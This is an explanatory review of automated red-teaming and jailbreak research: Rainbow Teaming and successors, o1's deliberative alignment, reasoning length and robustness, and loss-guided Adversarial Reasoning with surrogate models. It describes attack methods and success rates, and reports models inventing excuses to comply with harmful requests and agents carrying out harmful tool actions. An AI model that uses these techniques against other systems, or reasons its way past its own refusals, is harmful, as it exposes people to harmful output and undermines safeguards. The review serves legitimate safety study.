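To test whether training on the prompts could make a model more resistant to attack, Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, containing 1,500 prompts. They trained the model on the prompts from 12 archives, each paired with a refusal written by a larger Llama 2 model, and tested it on the other 300 prompts. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench, which was not used in training, fell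 from 14% to 0%. Scores on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

The researchers then ran Rainbow Teaming again from the start against the hardened model. After 2,000 iterations, its attacks succeeded in 39% of the cells, far below the original 92% but far above the 0.3% on the held-out prompts. Those prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested whether training had closed the gaps those searches had found, while the new search could find gaps that remained.

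Samvelyan and colleagues ran only one round of attack and training, but they expect more rounds to lower the rate further. According to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

### RainbowPlus and other changes to the algorithm

A Rainbow Teaming archive holds at most 100 prompts, and each replacement discards a prompt that may have been nearly as good. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell hold any number of prompts and also changes the judging. In each iteration, the attacker writes up to 20 candidates for the destination cell, a small version of Llama Guard scores the target's answer to each one separately, and every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6 is added to the cell. If the greengrocer prompt had worked, RainbowPlus would have kept both it and the river prompt.

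Scoring 20 new prompts separately takes 20 judgements, while comparing each of them with 50 stored prompts would take up to 1,000.

Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming on four open models, starting from prompts in six datasets. According to the abstract, RainbowPlus yielded 10,418 prompts on Ministral-8B, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100, and had a success rate of 95.55% against 54.36%. But the two RainbowPlus figures come from different versions of the method. The 95.55% belongs to a version that kept only the best-scoring prompt in each cell. The version that kept thousands of prompts had a success rate of 87.39% on the same dataset.

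The extra prompts may not add much variety either. RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming had nearly equal diversity scores on three of the four models, and RainbowPlus scored lower on the fourth. Dang and colleagues calculated this score only for the version with one prompt per cell, because scoring the full collection would have taken too long.

The comparison probably overstates RainbowPlus's advantage. The rerun of Rainbow Teaming used half as many iterations as the original and an attacker model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It succeeded only 36% to 47% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, about half the original rate on Llama 3 8B. The final judge was also a larger version of the Llama Guard model that had guided RainbowPlus's search. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that guiding the search with Llama Guard scores raised the success rate measured by Llama Guard but lowered the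 rate measured by GPT-4.

On HarmBench's 400 requests, RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% across 12 models. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the nine other attacks compared, averaged 77.2% and took about nine times as long. Ten of the 12 models were open models with about 7 billion parameters, and for those ten, the other attacks' figures came from earlier papers. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, RainbowPlus had a success rate of only 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

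*T-MAP* (2026) adapts the search to agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and a file system. An agent may agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out, so its reply doesn't reliably show whether the attack succeeded. T-MAP adds a model that examines the agent's actions to identify why the parent prompt worked and why the destination cell's current prompt failed. T-MAP also records which tool calls tend to succeed after which others. The attacker receives both the analysis and the record before it writes a new prompt. Across five tool environments, T-MAP filled 57.8% of cells with prompts that led to a completed harmful action, compared with 32.5% for a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming.

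*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), another successor, instead uses the archive as a source of training examples for several specialised attacker models, partly because a single attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat the same attacks.

### Coverage and success rate

Quality-diversity studies usually report coverage, the share of cells that contain anything, which does not measure danger. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, built an archive of attack recipes, each combining a strategy, a way of encoding the text and a prompt length. The search filled 36 of 216 cells across four models. All six strategies worked on one of the models, which had no dedicated safety training. The search never reached the other 180 combinations, so the empty cells are not evidence that the targets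 were safe against them.

A filled cell may not contain a working attack. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 625 cells, with one axis for how indirect a request is and another for how much authority its writer claims. Of the three main target models, GPT-5-Mini had the most cells filled (72%), but none had an answer that counted as unsafe. GPT-OSS-20B had 36% of its cells filled, and 146 cells had unsafe answers.

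The QD-Score, which adds up the fitness of all filled cells, was meant to combine quality with coverage. It was higher for GPT-5-Mini (213), which the search never jailbroke, than for GPT-OSS-20B (166), because hundreds of middling scores added up to more than a smaller number of high ones.

The most useful result is often the map itself, because an overall success rate doesn't show developers which kinds of attack still work. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The newest, Gemma 4, had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 12.3%, down from 33.7% for Gemma 3. The rate for cybercrime had dropped from 83% to 2%, but the rate for misinformation was still 53%.

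These category figures are rough, since they come from three runs per model and vary a lot between runs. They also depend on what counts as a success. The first version of the study counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, which made the overall rates two to three times as high.

### Categories chosen by hand

An archive can show diversity only along the axes its designers chose. If the ten styles do not include asking in a foreign language, nothing directs Rainbow Teaming to try it, and the archive can be full without showing that anything is missing. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation, which RainbowPlus shares.

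Defenders may also know the categories. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations carry out red teaming, testers described defence teams that had prepared for the listed risks, which made attacks from the list less useful.

Prompts in different cells can also be the same attack worded differently. *T-MAP* points out that an attacker could fill much of an archive by applying each style in turn to one sequence of tool calls.

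One answer is that hand-picked categories are still better than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues argue that measures based on word overlap or sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) can miss differences in attack strategy. Two prompts may also use the same trick while sharing almost no words. Named categories at least give a safety team something to act on.

A second answer is to check diversity with a measure that the search did not use. *T-MAP* counted the different sequences of tool calls that led to a completed attack, and found an average of 21.8 per environment for its own method and 12.8 for the Rainbow-style search. This is good evidence that T-MAP's extra successes were not all duplicates, but the measure works only for attacks that involve a sequence of actions.

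The list of attack styles can also grow. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) can add new attack methods to its toolbox and keeps a memory of which combinations have worked, but it still needs a source of new methods.

Shelar and Desell (2026) drop the grid in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. They let groups of similar prompts, which they call species, form during the search. They measured similarity either by sentence embeddings or by whether a model classifies two prompts as implying each other. They formed groups either by closeness to the group's best prompt or by chains of neighbours. A chain can group prompts that have little in common, such as a question about medals and one about uniforms, linked through a question about soldiers.

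The embedding measure produced groups that mostly stuck to one topic. The implication measure combined with chains produced a few huge groups with mixed topics. In all four combinations, the highest-scoring prompts became less varied in meaning as the search went on, and having more species did not reliably prevent this. Removing the categories therefore moved the human choice to the similarity measure, where it is harder to see.

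### Results on reasoning models

Samvelyan and colleagues attacked models that answer directly. At least two later quality-diversity studies have included reasoning models, and their findings on one of these models differ sharply.

Munshi and colleagues gave MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP 15,000 queries each. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found 146 unsafe cells, PAIR 73 and TAP 68, although PAIR filled far more cells overall. On GPT-5-Mini, none of the three found any unsafe cells. *T-MAP* also used GPT-5-Mini, as its main target, and got its 57.8% on that model with only 300 prompts per environment.

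The most obvious difference is that *T-MAP* gave the model tools and counted harmful actions, while Munshi and colleagues asked for text. A model may refuse to describe a fraud and still send a message that forms part of one. Persistence also mattered, because when *T-MAP* tried one prompt per cell with no search, only 1.9% of the prompts led to a completed attack.

There are also reasons to doubt the finding of zero unsafe cells on GPT-5-Mini. Every method that Munshi and colleagues ran on the model, including random prompts, peaked at a harm score of exactly 0.50, and a cell had to score above 0.50 to count as unsafe. The 0.50 looks more like a default score for refusals than a measured degree of harm. The researchers also limited each output to 500 tokens. If the limit included the reasoning trace, the model may sometimes have run out of tokens before it began its answer.

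*T-MAP* then tested nine recent models in one of its environments, where they could run code. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 complied more often. These models differ in their safety training and much else, so the comparison cannot show how much of the resistance came from reasoning.

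## Targets that reason before they answer (late 2024 to 2026)

OpenAI tested the effect of reasoning more directly on o1, the family of reasoning models it launched in late 2024. It taught the models to reason about a written safety policy in one project, and changed only how long they reasoned in another.

### Teaching a model its own safety policy

AI companies write detailed policies on what their models may say. In earlier forms of safety training, the policy served only to label example answers as good or bad, and the model learned from the labels. It had to work out the rules for itself, and then apply them without any time to think about borderline cases. Melody Guan and colleagues designed deliberative alignment to remove both handicaps. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

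1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model requests that raise safety questions, together with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the bad ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same traces and answers without it.
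4. The model answers more requests, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that the second model scores highly.

Suppose the policy is never to write the word "purple". In step 2, the model is given this rule and a question about the US medal for wounded soldiers. It writes a trace noting that "Purple Heart" contains the banned word, then declines to name the medal. In step 3, the model is given only the question, so it can reproduce the trace only by recalling the rule. If the training works, it will also recall the rule when someone asks about Prince's 1984 album, *Purple Rain*. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand, which makes the training data cheap to produce.

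In OpenAI's published example, a user encoded a request in a simple cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decoded the request, identified the attempt to trick it, and reviewed the policy on helping people break the law. It then refused in eight words, without mentioning any of this.

### o1 against known jailbreaks

In its system card for o1, a safety report, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 71.3% of the time and o1 92%. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, so it also matters how often a model complies with harmless requests that sound dangerous. GPT-4o complied with 92.4% of these and o1 with 94%.

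The system card also covers jailbreaks from four sources: real ChatGPT traffic, publicly known examples, human red teamers, and an academic benchmark called StrongREJECT. The o1 models did better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT. According to Guan and colleagues, o1 also balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless questions better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

OpenAI scored StrongREJECT with the measure goodness@0.1. It combined each harmful request with every jailbreak on a list, then averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of answers to that request. With 35 jailbreaks, these are the answers to the three or four that worked best. This is stricter than averaging over the whole list. It corresponds to an attacker who knows which existing jailbreaks work best on each request but never invents a new one.

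One of the system card's tests closely resembles the purple example. OpenAI instructed the models never to output a certain phrase, such as "access granted", and then tried to trick them into saying it. When the trick came from a user, GPT-4o withheld the phrase 74% of the time and o1 withheld it 91% of the time. When the trick came in a message from the app's developer, o1 did worse than GPT-4o, withholding the phrase 70% of the time compared with 82%. OpenAI had also trained o1 to rank instructions by who gave them, so neither result reflects deliberation alone.

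The same problem affects every comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, because the models differ in whether they reason, what they learned about the policy and much else. Other developers may also not get the same benefit from deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a safety gap remained in models trained by this method from a stronger teacher model, and traced the unsafe behaviour to the base model.

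### Changing only the amount of reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of test-time compute, or how much a model reasons before it answers. They attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several compute levels. They did not train the models to resist these attacks and, in the text experiments, did not warn them.

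Most of the tasks had harmless goals and, as with the purple rule, a simple, unambiguous test of whether an attack had worked. In one group, the model received an arithmetic problem and a block of text it was told to ignore. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

The researchers tried several attacks, including one that filled the block with examples of wrong answers and one that used the model's weights. They also built a loop much like PAIR's, in which a smaller reasoning model wrote an attack, received a description of the target's behavior, reasoned about why the attack had failed and tried again, up to 25 times. This attacker could choose its own strategy, whereas PAIR's instructions describe a persuasion strategy.

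On arithmetic problems, the attacks' success rate fell as the target reasoned more, often to almost zero. The same happened when the attacker tried to make the target break an unambiguous rule from OpenAI's guidelines. Instructions planted in web pages, a form of prompt injection, also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough. Sometimes attacks first became more successful as reasoning increased. For example, if the attacker wants the right answer multiplied by seven, a model that barely reasons may be unable to compute it.

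With harmful requests, by contrast, an attacker model that could rewrite a request freely usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. But when harmful requests from the same benchmark were combined with the fixed list of 35 prewritten jailbreaks, the target models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned more.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the recorded jailbreaks to errors by the judge. Early on, the attacker typically removed the harmful purpose from its request and asked for general information on the topic. The target answered, as its policy allowed. The judge then recorded a jailbreak because it found the answer relevant to the original request.

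Suppose a target's only rule is not to write the word "purple". If the attacker asks for the web code of the colour halfway between red and blue, the target can reply "800080" without breaking that rule. A judge that searches for the word will count the attack as a failure, while one that checks whether the reply identifies the colour will count it as a success. More reasoning won't change the reply, because the target has already applied the rule correctly.

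This explanation is plausible, but an attacker who wanted the information now has it, whether or not the policy allowed the answer. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a safe answer: the model must distinguish instructions from other text, a suitable policy must exist, the model must know it, and the model must apply it correctly to unfamiliar cases. They studied only the last and found that extra reasoning helps. Deliberative alignment mainly helps the model know the policy, and neither it nor extra reasoning can fix gaps in the policy.

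### Forty human testers

Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human red teamers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the four other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
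| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

A success took about twice as many attempts on average at level 5, the highest, as at level 1. These averages are imprecise because each comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the standard error would be about 2.4 attempts at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5. The gap between them would then be a little over twice its standard error, and the differences among the middle three levels are too small to distinguish from chance.

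The results for prompts from other levels probably exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. The prompts tried at level 1 had all jailbroken the model at higher levels, while those tried at level 5 had all jailbroken it at lower ones. Samvelyan and colleagues found with Rainbow Teaming that prompts were more likely to work on other models if they had broken a safer one. The prompts tried at level 1 may therefore have been stronger, which would make reasoning look helpful even if it made no difference to how well the model spotted a given trick.

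More reasoning didn't always help. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the longest reasoning than on answers with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was sometimes stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself.

### The same test on open models

OpenAI's study covered only its own models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, using limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. At the limit, the program ended the reasoning and made the model give a final answer.

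Longer reasoning helped models resist prompt injection and attempts to extract a secret from their instructions. QwQ-32B resisted injections about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to extraction rose from about 60% to 80%. Reasoning length made hardly any difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to resolve, but their test allows another explanation. In the injection test, the prompt told the model to follow no other instructions in the data, so longer reasoning gave the model more chances to notice that rule. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on rules it had learned in training. If it had learned few, more reasoning would help little.

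*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this second explanation. It proposes that test-time compute helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data, and reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. Even light training on attacked examples can increase the benefit. Developers therefore can't rely on longer reasoning to make up for skipped safety training.

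### Reasoning models with little safety training

Developers trained many open reasoning models on mathematics and code and did little else. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) tested whether such models are safer than the ones they replace. It compared three reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using 35 sets of attacks from a standard testing tool. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others.

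That difference was small on average, but some sets showed large differences, in both directions. Reasoning models complied with 65.5% of open requests for malicious software, compared with 84.4% for the other models. But attacks from TAP, the tree search, succeeded 63% of the time on reasoning models and 31% on the others. TAP's success rate was 3.7% on DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% on DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. TAP was only one of the 35 sets, so its results barely moved the average.

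The seemingly alarming TAP result for reasoning models rests on very little data. All six TAP success rates are whole multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from 27 answers. The researchers sampled each prompt three times, which would make nine prompts. The tool probably replayed nine stored TAP prompts instead of running a new search against each target. If so, the result shows that R1 was much easier to fool with those nine prompts, but not how it would respond to an attacker that adapts.

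The third pair is also evidence against the general claim that reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak. The TAP prompts jailbroke Nvidia's reasoning version of Llama 25.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for Meta's original. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's model had some defence that the other two reasoning models lacked.

### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Training on harmless material can also undo a model's refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to nine open models that had received reasoning training on mathematics, science or code. The rate of harmful answers rose from less than 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it.

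The traces show part of the reason. Suppose a model has learned not to write "purple" and is then trained on mathematics. When asked what colour amethysts are, it might write in its trace that it isn't supposed to name this colour, then add that the user may be a jeweller who needs it for a label. The user has said nothing about being a jeweller, but the model uses this invented excuse to justify writing the word. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the user hasn't tried to deceive the model.

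The models tested could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked only to classify them. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model acknowledged in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. The models did not copy their excuses from their training data. One family had learned from only 1,000 science and puzzle examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in them.

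To test whether the excuses cause the harmful answers, Yong and Bach measured two patterns in a model's internal activity, one associated with compliance and the other with judging a request harmful. For each of 102 traces that contained an excuse, they restarted the model just before the excuse and had it write the sentence again until it produced one without an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements changed either score by at most 0.2. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness pattern after an excuse, the model began to refuse again.

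This is strong evidence that the excuses matter, at least in the one model examined this closely. But only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, followed a trace that contained an excuse. The rest may come from a general increase in compliance, which was visible in the model's activity before it began writing its trace.

To remedy this, Yong and Bach retrained one model from the start, adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to its 1,000 science examples. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics and science. Its reasoning still contained excuses for complying in about 37% of the cases where its answer was safe.

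*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of models that do and don't reason about safety. The researchers trained one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in several ways, using matched prompts and computation. Their method, TARS, first trains the model briefly on reasoning examples. It then uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests, including harmful prompts found by Rainbow Teaming. The mixture is essential because when the researchers used only harmful requests, the model learned to refuse everything and almost stopped reasoning.

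The TARS model was harder to break with PAIR and GCG than models trained without reasoning or models that had only imitated written examples of reasoning. It also wrote longer reasoning traces for ambiguous requests. So reasoning can make a model safer against an automated attacker, but the benefit depends on what the model has learned to reason about.

### What changes for an attacker like PAIR

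PAIR's attacker learns from the target's replies. The target's reasoning could interfere with this in four ways, and researchers have measured some of them better than others.

The best-measured finding is that a target that reasons about safety detects disguised intent more often. The o1 models resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, and their resistance improved with more reasoning. This holds for fixed disguises and for models with suitable training, but it did not hold for DeepSeek-R1 with the stored TAP prompts, or for o1 when an attacker model could keep rewriting a harmful request.

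A second effect is that refusals probably carry less information. This is an inference from the form of the replies. In OpenAI's cipher example, the trace contained a full account of what had given the user away, and the reply contained none of it. To see how much this could matter, suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, and a failure can look like any of $k$ equally likely replies. The average information in a reply, in bits, is

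$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + (1-p)\log_2 k.$$

One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and four equally likely kinds of failure (perhaps a synonym, a partial answer, a change of subject and a refusal with reasons), the attacker gets 2.19 bits per attempt. If every failure produces the same short refusal, the attacker gets 0.29 bits.

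Refusals give PAIR so little feedback that it is close to guessing, and 90 queries in one stream are no more effective than 90 separate first attempts. Later methods such as Adversarial Reasoning look for feedback that refusals don't provide.

Deliberative alignment can produce partial answers as well as short refusals, because a developer can specify when the model should help with the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. An attacker can infer from a partial answer roughly what the model will and won't help with. In Zaremba and colleagues' loop, the attacker evidently got enough feedback to succeed on harmful requests within a few attempts.

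The third effect is that longer reasoning takes more computation, which raises an attacker's costs by an amount that can only be estimated here. Suppose an answer takes 300 tokens. If the reasoning before it grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, each query uses 6.6 times as many tokens. If the number of attempts also doubles, as it did for the human testers, each success takes about 13 times as many. Even at that length, PAIR's full budget of 90 queries would use less than half a million tokens, which would cost under $5 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Ordinary customers would also wait and pay for the longer reasoning, unless the model reasons at length only on doubtful requests, as the TARS model tended to do.

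The fourth effect depends on whether the attacker can see the trace. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hid theirs, while xAI's Grok and open models showed them. A visible trace can reveal forbidden content even when the answer doesn't. A model that writes "the answer is the Purple Heart, but I must not say so" has already given the word away. If every token of the trace has at least a probability $p_*$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a trace of $L$ tokens does so is at least

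$$1-(1-p_*)^L.$$

For a probability of one in 10,000 per token, this is 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000.

Wu and colleagues measured this by checking only the traces. For one model with 14 billion parameters, the share of traces free of injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. These declines are expected, since a longer text has more room for forbidden content. How much they matter depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker seeking a secret password can read it in a visible trace as easily as in the answer, but one who wants the model to send an email gains nothing if the model merely mentions the instruction in its trace.

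Hiding the trace prevents this kind of leak, which has been measured. It also stops the attacker from reading why an attempt failed, though the value of that feedback is only inferred. When Kim, Tajwar and colleagues ran PAIR, they showed its attacker and judge only the target's final answers. The TARS model's greater resistance therefore combines the effects of better judgement, less informative replies and a hidden trace.

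Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't always keep it from attackers. OpenAI shows ChatGPT users a summary of the reasoning, which may give an attacker some of the clues that the full reasoning would. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues describe, people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their full reasoning. Each model did so at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

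## How the attack loop was changed for reasoning targets (2025 to 2026)

PAIR's attacker gets little information when every failed attempt returns the same short refusal. *BrainwashedLLM* (2026), which describes a search for weaknesses in models' reasoning, reports the same limitation. Since early 2025, researchers have tried to get more information from each failure, either by reading the probabilities behind the refusal or by having the target explain it.

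### Telling one refusal from another

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) guides its search with the loss that GCG minimises, which falls as the target becomes more likely to begin its answer with a chosen opening. This loss changes even when every answer is a refusal. The method uses the loss without computing its gradient, so it needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights, and a language model can still write the prompts.

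Suppose the target must never write "purple". The attacker asks about amethysts and then about the medal for wounded soldiers, and the target refuses both times in the same words. PAIR's judge gives both attempts the lowest score. But the probability that the answer would begin with "Purple" might have been 0.1% for the first question and 2% for the second. The losses (negative log probabilities) would then be 6.9 and 3.9, and the lower loss signals to the attacker that the medal question came closer.

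TAP's ten-point scale had added little, probably because a judge gives nearly every refusal the same low score. The loss can still rank one refusal above another.

The loss is still only a rough predictor of success. On average, successful attempts had lower losses than failed ones, but when attacks on one hardened model succeeded, its responses did not begin with the chosen opening. Sometimes the model refused first and then complied.

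### How Adversarial Reasoning searches

PAIR revises prompts. Adversarial Reasoning revises the instructions from which the attacker writes its prompts, which Sabbaghi and colleagues call a reasoning string. The program begins with a simple template and repeats five steps, up to 15 times:

1. Attack: the attacker writes 16 prompts from the current instructions. The target answers them, a judge checks for a jailbreak, and the program records each prompt's loss.
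2. Compare: a feedback model receives a sample of these prompts, sorted by loss, and explains in words why the better ones are better. It does this eight times, with different samples.
3. Refine: a refiner model uses each of the eight explanations to write a new version of the instructions.
4. Verify: the attacker writes 16 prompts from each new version, and the program measures their losses.
5. Select: the program adds the new versions to a list of at most 32, drops the worst if the list is full, and starts the next round from the best one.

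The score for a set of instructions $S$ is the lowest loss among the prompts $P_1, \dots, P_{16}$ that the attacker writes from it:

$$V(S) = \min_i \mathcal{L}(P_i).$$

Sabbaghi and colleagues use the minimum rather than the average because one working prompt is enough.

In the purple example, the feedback model might identify that questions asking for a proper name have lower losses than questions about colours. The refiner then instructs the attacker to ask for names. If all eight new versions are worse than an older one on the list, the next round goes back to the older one. PAIR lacks this backtracking, since a PAIR stream can only continue from its latest attempt or stop.

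Step-by-step verifiers come from work on mathematical reasoning, where a trained model scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer. This method uses the loss as the verifier, which requires no training. Despite the method's name, the attack uses no reasoning model. In the main experiments, the open model Mixtral 8x7B, which answers directly, was the attacker, the feedback model and the refiner.

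### Results against PAIR and TAP

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the method on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench. They gave PAIR and TAP the same attacker model, Mixtral. HarmBench's judge scored the answers. Three jailbreaking experts then checked every success without knowing which method had produced it, and a success counted only if all three agreed.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
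|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, hardened | 2% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B, hardened | 6% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2, hardened | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The hardened models had received extra training to resist attacks. Across the five targets, Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 181 of 250 tasks, TAP on 148 and PAIR on 126. A 12-point lead on one target is only six tasks, but Adversarial Reasoning beat TAP on four targets and tied on the fifth. The only attack that did better than Adversarial Reasoning on any target combined a handwritten template with random search. It succeeded on every task against Llama-3-8B but on none against two of the hardened models.

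Adversarial Reasoning also gained more from later rounds than PAIR did. When Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from its usual three rounds to 15 against Llama-2-7B, the extra rounds produced only two more jailbreaks, 11% of PAIR's total. Adversarial Reasoning found 37% of its jailbreaks on that target after the third round, and 57% of its jailbreaks on the hardened Llama-3-8B. After a few refusals, PAIR's attacker tended to drift away from the original request to avoid another refusal, a problem TAP's off-topic filter was meant to fix.

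The reported figure is 48 queries per success, compared with 33 for PAIR and 20 for TAP. It must count only the successful searches, because 69 failures at 240 queries each would add about 91 queries to every success. It also excludes the losses measured in step 4, up to 1,920 per task. A search that succeeds in the third round sends 48 prompts for a full answer, but it has already measured 256 losses in the first two rounds. Measuring a loss takes less compute than generating an answer, because the target only has to process the prompt and the chosen opening, but a company selling access to its model would still see those requests.

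### A larger gain for weak attackers

Adversarial Reasoning helped most when the attacker was weak. Against Llama-3-8B, replacing Mixtral with the older, much weaker Vicuna as the attacker cut PAIR's success rate from 66% to 20% and TAP's from 76% to 18%. Adversarial Reasoning's rate fell only from 88% to 64%, nearly matching PAIR's with Mixtral. Vicuna also did the feedback and refining, so it had no help from a stronger model.

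A plausible explanation is that PAIR's attacker has to work out from a refusal why the attempt failed, and Vicuna is bad at this. Comparing two prompts, with the better one already marked, is easier.

To test whether the ranking mattered, the researchers took ten tasks that the method had solved after more than one round and reran them with the prompts in the wrong order. The method solved five with the order reversed and four with it shuffled. The researchers compare this with ten out of ten for the correct order, but that score was guaranteed because they had picked tasks the method had already solved. The attacker's prompts vary randomly between runs, so a second run in the correct order might also have failed on some tasks. The ranking's real effect is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

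PAIR with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the attacker succeeded on 16% of tasks against both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR's other results on these targets were 16% and 20%, respectively, so in this test the attacker's better reasoning did not make up for poor feedback.

### Borrowing probabilities from other models

To calculate the loss, the attacker needs the probability of one particular opening, even when the target is very unlikely to write it. Most commercial services return only text. OpenAI revealed the five most likely tokens at each step for GPT-4, and earlier researchers had worked out the remaining probabilities from those, but Sabbaghi and colleagues could not count on that feature lasting. They could not get full probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, even though its weights are public, because it was too big for their own hardware and the service they rented did not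 return them.

The solution is a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target during the search. Sabbaghi and colleagues used three (Llama-2, the hardened Llama-3-8B and R2D2) and averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(P) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathcal{L}_{M_i}(P),$$

where $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the surrogates. A prompt that lowers this average has moved three differently trained models towards complying, so it has a better chance of working on a fourth.

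After the search, the program can send the real target only the best prompt, or all 240 prompts from the 15 rounds. Against o1-preview, sending one prompt found with a single surrogate succeeded on 10% to 14% of tasks, while sending all 240 with the averaged loss succeeded on 56%. This second version succeeded on 36% of tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28% for TAP, but on only 2% against Cygnet, a hardened model with a strict safety filter.

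For comparison, PAIR succeeded on 16% of tasks against o1-preview and TAP on 20%. Some of the difference may come from the number of attempts, since PAIR usually uses only 60 to 90 queries. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, a 16% rate would rise to between 37% and 50% with 240 attempts. The true rise would be smaller because tasks differ in difficulty, but the 40-point gap still overstates how much the loss helps.

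Averaging over surrogates seems to help mostly on difficult targets. The best single surrogate reached 30% on o1-preview and 18% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half the rates reached by averaging. On GPT-4o, averaging did slightly worse than the best single surrogate (86% against 94%).

Days before the paper appeared, the same researchers published other figures through Cisco, which had bought the company where some of them worked. Fortune (2025) reported that the attack in that study had a 26% success rate against o1-preview. This is close to the paper's results with a single surrogate (24% and 30% for the two best), so the paper's later figure of 56% may come from a better version of the attack.

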